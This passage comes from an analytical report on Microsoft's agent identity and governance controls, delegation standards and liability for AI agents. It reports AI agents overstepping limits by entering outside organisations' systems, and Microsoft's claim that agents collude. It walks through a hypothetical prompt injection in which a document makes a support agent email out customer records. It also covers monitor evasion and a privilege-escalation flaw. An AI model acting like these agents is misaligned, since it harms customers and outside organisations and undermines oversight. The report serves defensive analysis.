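| Conditional Access | Entra ID P1 or Microsoft 365 E3 |
| Identity risk detection | Entra ID P2, Microsoft 365 E5 or Entra Suite |
| Access packages and sponsor workflows | Entra ID P1 or Microsoft 365 E3 |
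| Network controls | Entra Internet Access, sold separately or in Entra Suite |

Entra Diff's *Licensing Conditional Access* (2026) shows that by August 2026 Microsoft had changed its documentation to say that Conditional Access for agents requires an Agent 365 licence. The documentation had previously said that the licence would be required "starting soon".

In *Microsoft Agent 365 a Promising Work in Progress*, the Gartner analysts Goss, Martí and Wilson (2026) advised companies in March to evaluate the product but delay buying it until its features matured. They called it "not yet a complete agent governance solution" and considered it premium-priced. Microsoft has since added many features, so the case for waiting is weaker now, but several of them are still in preview.

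An organisation that doesn't buy Agent 365 can still give agents narrow permissions in each system they use, forbid shared accounts and keep its own list of agents, but it would have to do more of that work by hand or buy another vendor's tools. Topedia's *Licensing updates for Microsoft Cloud products* (2026) explains that licences are strictly necessary only for people who use premium features, but that unlicensed users have no right to Agent 365's protections. Microsoft's own documentation is stricter and requires a licence for any use of Agent ID features. A company that licenses only some of its staff could have well-protected agents in one department and poorly protected ones in another, all with access to the same files.

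## Where the approach has been tested, and who answers for an agent

Microsoft created a role in Entra, Agent ID Administrator, for people who manage agent identities and the blueprints behind them. In February 2026, researchers at Silverfort, which sells identity security, found that anyone with this role could also take over service principals (Entra's records for software) unrelated to agents. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* explains that that person could then act as the software and use whatever access it had. In a test, the researchers took over a service principal with Global Administrator rights, which would have given them control of the whole directory.

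About 99% of the customer environments that Silverfort examined had at least one software account with powerful permissions. Hackread's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID Flaw Enabled Tenant Takeover via Privilege Escalation* and a caption in Silverfort's own post apply the figure to business networks in general, but the data came only from Silverfort's customers. Slightly more than half of the environments used agent identities, but the administrator role was not yet in wide use, so the flaw probably exposed far fewer organisations than the 99% suggests. Silverfort did not report any real attacks. It told Microsoft about the flaw on 1 March, while Agent ID was still in preview, and Microsoft finished rolling out a fix by 9 April. People with the role can no longer change who owns software accounts that don't belong to agents.

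According to Silverfort, an agent identity is a special kind of service principal, and Microsoft had not properly limited the role's powers to that kind. This is a drawback of Jakkal's advice to extend existing systems. Building agent identities on an old account type let Microsoft reuse that type's logs and access rules, but it also meant that a mistake in the new part could expose the old one. A separate system for agents would have had its own bugs, and security teams would have had less practice monitoring it, so the flaw is a weak argument against agent identities. It does give good reason to apply least privilege to the people who manage agents. Microsoft's documentation described the role as privileged, but the Entra admin pages did not mark it that way, so administrators may have assigned it too freely.

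### An agent tricked by a document

Unlike the Entra flaw, some security problems involve an AI model. Suppose an insurance company has a support agent with an Agent ID and a sponsor, and the agent is allowed to read customer records and send email. A complaint arrives as a document with hidden instructions for the agent to collect every customer's record and email the records to an outside address.

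This is a confused deputy problem. The agent is the deputy because the company has authorized it to open customer records, which the attacker can't do. The records system checks only whether the agent has permission. Programs had this problem long before AI, but prompt injection makes agents especially prone to it.

As in the earlier invoice example, the agent's identity would not stop the attack. Afterwards, it would help an investigator find out which agent had asked for access and help an administrator disable only that agent.

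Least privilege would limit the damage, possibly to almost nothing. If the agent can open only the record of the customer whose complaint it is handling, the attacker gets one record, which may well be their own. The company could also restrict the agent to emailing addresses already on file. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) recommends relying mainly on such limits, because ordinary software enforces them and they hold even when someone tricks the model. But it acknowledges that they suit resources, like a folder, better than open-ended tasks. The support agent needs both customer records and email to do its job, and the harm comes from how it combines them.

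Data rules might stop the email. Purview can block a message that contains customer records if the company has labelled them as confidential. But a support agent has to write to people outside the company, often about their personal details, so banning all such messages would make the agent useless. A rule that looks for confidential data would also miss a harmful email that contains none, such as one telling customers to pay their premiums into a new bank account.

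Defender can inspect an agent's prompts and responses and block a risky action before it happens, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Targets AI-Era Threats with Project Perception and Stronger Agent Security*. This could stop the attack if Defender recognises the hidden instruction, but otherwise monitoring would only record the theft. An attacker can reword the instruction as often as they like to avoid detection.

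A person could also approve each unusual email. South and colleagues think this can help, but warn of "prompt fatigue", where people who get too many requests approve them without reading. Narrow permissions are probably the best protection in this example, since they don't depend on a person or filter spotting the attack.

### Agents that enter other organisations' systems

An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. By September 2026, Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in which its models entered real outside systems during security tests, as it described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In another case that year, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft warns AI agents "can't be trusted" despite investing billions*.

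Agent IDs would have done little to protect the organisations that were attacked. Entra issues an identity for use in one organisation's directory, and an outside company that doesn't rely on that directory has no reason to ask for it. An agent that breaks in is also unlikely to present it. The identity could help the agent's own organisation work out which agent was responsible and cut off its access to company systems. That would not necessarily end a break-in that used somebody else's credentials, so keeping the agent off outside networks would do more to protect other organisations.

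Jakkal's "double agent", in the sense of an agent that an attacker has manipulated, doesn't really fit these cases either.

### Microsoft's controls for "insider" agents

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, framed the problem more broadly in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, an essay he published on 10 October 2026. He argued that companies should treat AI models as insider risks, a term for dangers from people who already have access, such as an employee who leaks files or makes a bad mistake. His reasons were that nobody can trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or settings, and that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised. He started from a position close to Jakkal's, writing that companies already know how to handle powerful insiders by establishing their identity, limiting their privileges,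 logging their activity and containing them.

He went further than Jakkal in wanting the controls to sit outside the model, so that a company would not have to rely on the model's own account of its actions. He also wanted independent audits, quick disclosure of failures to anyone affected, and a way for an authorised person to stop a model mid-task.

On 19 October, Microsoft announced products based on this idea. Hayete Gallot, the head of Microsoft Security, wrote that frontier models "cannot be trusted", whoever builds them, and that agents will collude with one another "without needing to be compromised". Nadim Abdo, who runs Microsoft's identity business, presented the controls in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (2026).

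Each agent gets a risk score, which draws on signals from Microsoft's identity, device, cloud and network tools. The score rises when the agent's behaviour drifts from what its user or organisation intended. Digital Matters' *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026) and Riley (2026), in *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents*, describe how Conditional Access can then tighten its restrictions:

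- The agent loses the ability to change anything but can still read.
- It can reach less data and fewer parts of the network, and its temporary access ends early.
- A person has to approve its higher-impact actions.
- At the highest level of risk, the system isolates the agent or shuts it down.

These steps make sense for an agent that starts deleting files, but they are less reassuring for the insurer's support agent, which could leak records just by reading them and sending one email. The steps also take effect only after the score rises, and a single email could do all the damage before then.

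Another October control, which does not depend on a score, limits an agent to the access it needs for one task, for as long as the task lasts, and never gives it more authority than the person it works for. This is the real-time access Jakkal described in June, and it addresses her worry about agents that carry a colleague's permissions. It is less clear how the limit on authority would apply to an agent that runs overnight under its own permissions, since there is no user to compare it to.

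Microsoft also introduced Guardian Agents, which supervise other agents. When an agent's risk score changes, they investigate and can recommend containing the agent or contain it themselves. Riley reports that people keep control of policies and approval rules, and that the monitoring runs outside the agent's sandbox so that a compromised agent can't switch it off. Nine days earlier, Nadella had warned that using one opaque model to watch another can produce "nested black boxes". He still thought companies should use models to check each other, as long as firm limits remained outside the models. On those terms, Guardian Agents seem a reasonable addition to narrow permissions. They would be a poor replacement for them, because a supervising agent that reads a hijacked agent's files might come across the same hidden instructions.

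Digital Matters, citing GeekWire, reported in October that the controls were in private preview. Microsoft moved the risk scores to a wider preview in November, so there is little independent evidence yet of how well they work.

### Who is responsible

Suppose the insurer's agent does send out the customer records. The sign-in log identifies the agent, and the agent's sponsor field lists a claims manager, but neither the log nor the field determines who has to compensate the customers. The manager may never have seen the document or chosen the agent's permissions. Others who might be liable include the insurer, the administrator who gave the agent access to every record, the company that built the agent, the developer of its model, and the attacker, if they can be identified.

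In Microsoft's post on double agents, Bell wrote that companies must know who is accountable for each agent's "aligned behavior". This is a useful management rule because it gives somebody a reason to check on the agent. But the sponsor usually can't retrain the model or see why it did something, and being named in a directory doesn't by itself make a person legally liable or release anyone else from liability.

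Jakkal's comparison of agents with employees suggests that perhaps the insurer should be liable for its agent, as employers in many legal systems are liable for harm that their staff cause in the course of their work. That may be fair, but it needs its own argument, because much of what makes employees accountable, such as a company's power to discipline them and a court's power to order them to pay damages, doesn't apply to agents.

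Nadella said companies "can't outsource responsibility" for what AI does on their behalf, whatever assurances a model provider gives them. This is sensible advice for the insurer, but it is also convenient for Microsoft, which sells agents and security tools. It leaves open what Microsoft would owe customers if a flaw in its own product, like the one Silverfort found, led to a theft.

### Identities that outsiders can check

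Researchers were working on identities for AI before Jakkal took up the subject. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) compared these identities to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up its maintenance and incident history. The paper supports Jakkal's basic point that it is hard to investigate or stop an AI system without knowing which one it is. But the researchers wanted IDs that outsiders could see, with one for each "instance" (roughly a single chat session), whereas an Agent ID can cover many sessions with many users.

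One of their examples is an agent that recommends things to buy and watch, but malfunctions and starts spamming discussion forums. Each forum can block the agent, but it can move to another. If it has to show the same ID everywhere, the forums can all report it to the company running it, which can shut it down. In another example, an agent creates several others to make scam phone calls. Investigators trace the calls to the original agent, and then to its user, because each new agent's ID links to its creator's. Entra's tokens don't contain this link.

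Chan and colleagues, who proposed the IDs, warned that attackers could copy one and get an innocent user blamed, so they thought investigators should not treat IDs as conclusive evidence. They also noted that people who run agents on their own computers might not use IDs. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents. Chan and colleagues recommended limited experiments, mainly where agents make financial transactions or contact people, and did not want services to shut out every AI system without an ID.

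South and colleagues asked for something else that Jakkal's three steps leave out, which is proof of who authorised the agent. They proposed a system that works like this:

1. The user signs in with an identity provider, the kind of service behind "sign in with" buttons.
2. The user registers the agent with that provider.
3. The user signs a "delegation token", which names the user and the agent, and can limit what the agent may do and for how long.
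4. The agent shows the token to an outside service, which checks it with the provider before granting access.

A hotel could then check whether it was dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent was acting for, and whether that person had authorised it to book a room. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two standards that websites already use for logins and permissions, so it supports Jakkal's preference for building on what exists. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, later published the paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025).

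Delegation gets harder when agents pass work to each other. For example, a sales manager might ask an agent to arrange a trip. That agent asks a second to find a hotel, and the second asks a third to pay, so the hotel deals only with the third. *AI Identity*, a review from April 2026, found no production-ready standard that would let every system in such a chain verify that the request began with the manager. According to the review, agents often either reuse the person's token, which makes them look like that person, or rely on API keys with very broad access.

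Two proposals aim to fix this. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) would require systems to check the whole chain, and would prevent any agent from passing on more permission than it had. *Provable Authority* (2026) comes about as close as the research does to treating agents like employees. It would check each agent against the company's record of who may delegate what, the same one it uses for human staff. If the manager could spend at most $2,000 on a trip, her agents would have the same limit.

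Payment companies are also building identities that work between organisations. *Provable Authority* cites a Visa protocol that authenticates agents to merchants, and a Google one that records a user's approval as a signed document tied to a particular purchase. Microsoft's November 2026 extension of Agent IDs to agents from Salesforce, OpenAI and others helps a customer manage those agents in its own directory, but it doesn't give another organisation, such as a hotel or hospital, a way to check them.

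Even a perfect delegation record would leave some disputes open. It could prove that the manager told an agent to book a hotel for under $2,000, but it wouldn't settle who should pay if the agent booked one in the wrong city.

### Whether existing security programmes can cover agents

After Microsoft's 2026 Build conference, the analyst firm theCUBE Research argued in *What Microsoft Build 2026 Means for AI Agent Security and Governance* (2026) that companies cannot manage AI security as an extension of their "application security programs". Those programmes test software before release, on the assumption that it will behave much the same afterwards. But an agent's model may change after release, and the agent's decisions depend on information that did not exist when developers wrote the code.

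TheCUBE Research's objection is narrow because it concerns how companies test software, whereas Jakkal mostly wanted to extend identities, access rules and monitoring, which operate while an agent is running. The firm also approved of Microsoft's agent registry and listed agent identity and governed access among the foundations of AI security.

In her June interview with CRN, Jakkal argued for familiar tools because security teams already suffer from "so much tool fragmentation". TheCUBE Research gives her some support, describing security teams that manage identity, cloud systems and AI through separate tools while attackers move freely between them. But this is mainly a reason to put new controls where staff will use them, and it doesn't show that the old controls are enough. The support agent example suggests they aren't, since the agent could pass every identity and permission check and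 still send the wrong email.

If an agent has been making bad decisions for weeks, theCUBE Research argues, a company has to work out what information the agent had, what it did and which other processes it affected. Microsoft's logs help with this, and theCUBE Research calls them a meaningful early step. But it considers understanding why an agent took a particular action to be a harder problem, which the industry is still working on. Gallot seems to agree, since she wrote in October, according to Riley, that future controls should explain why an agent acts.
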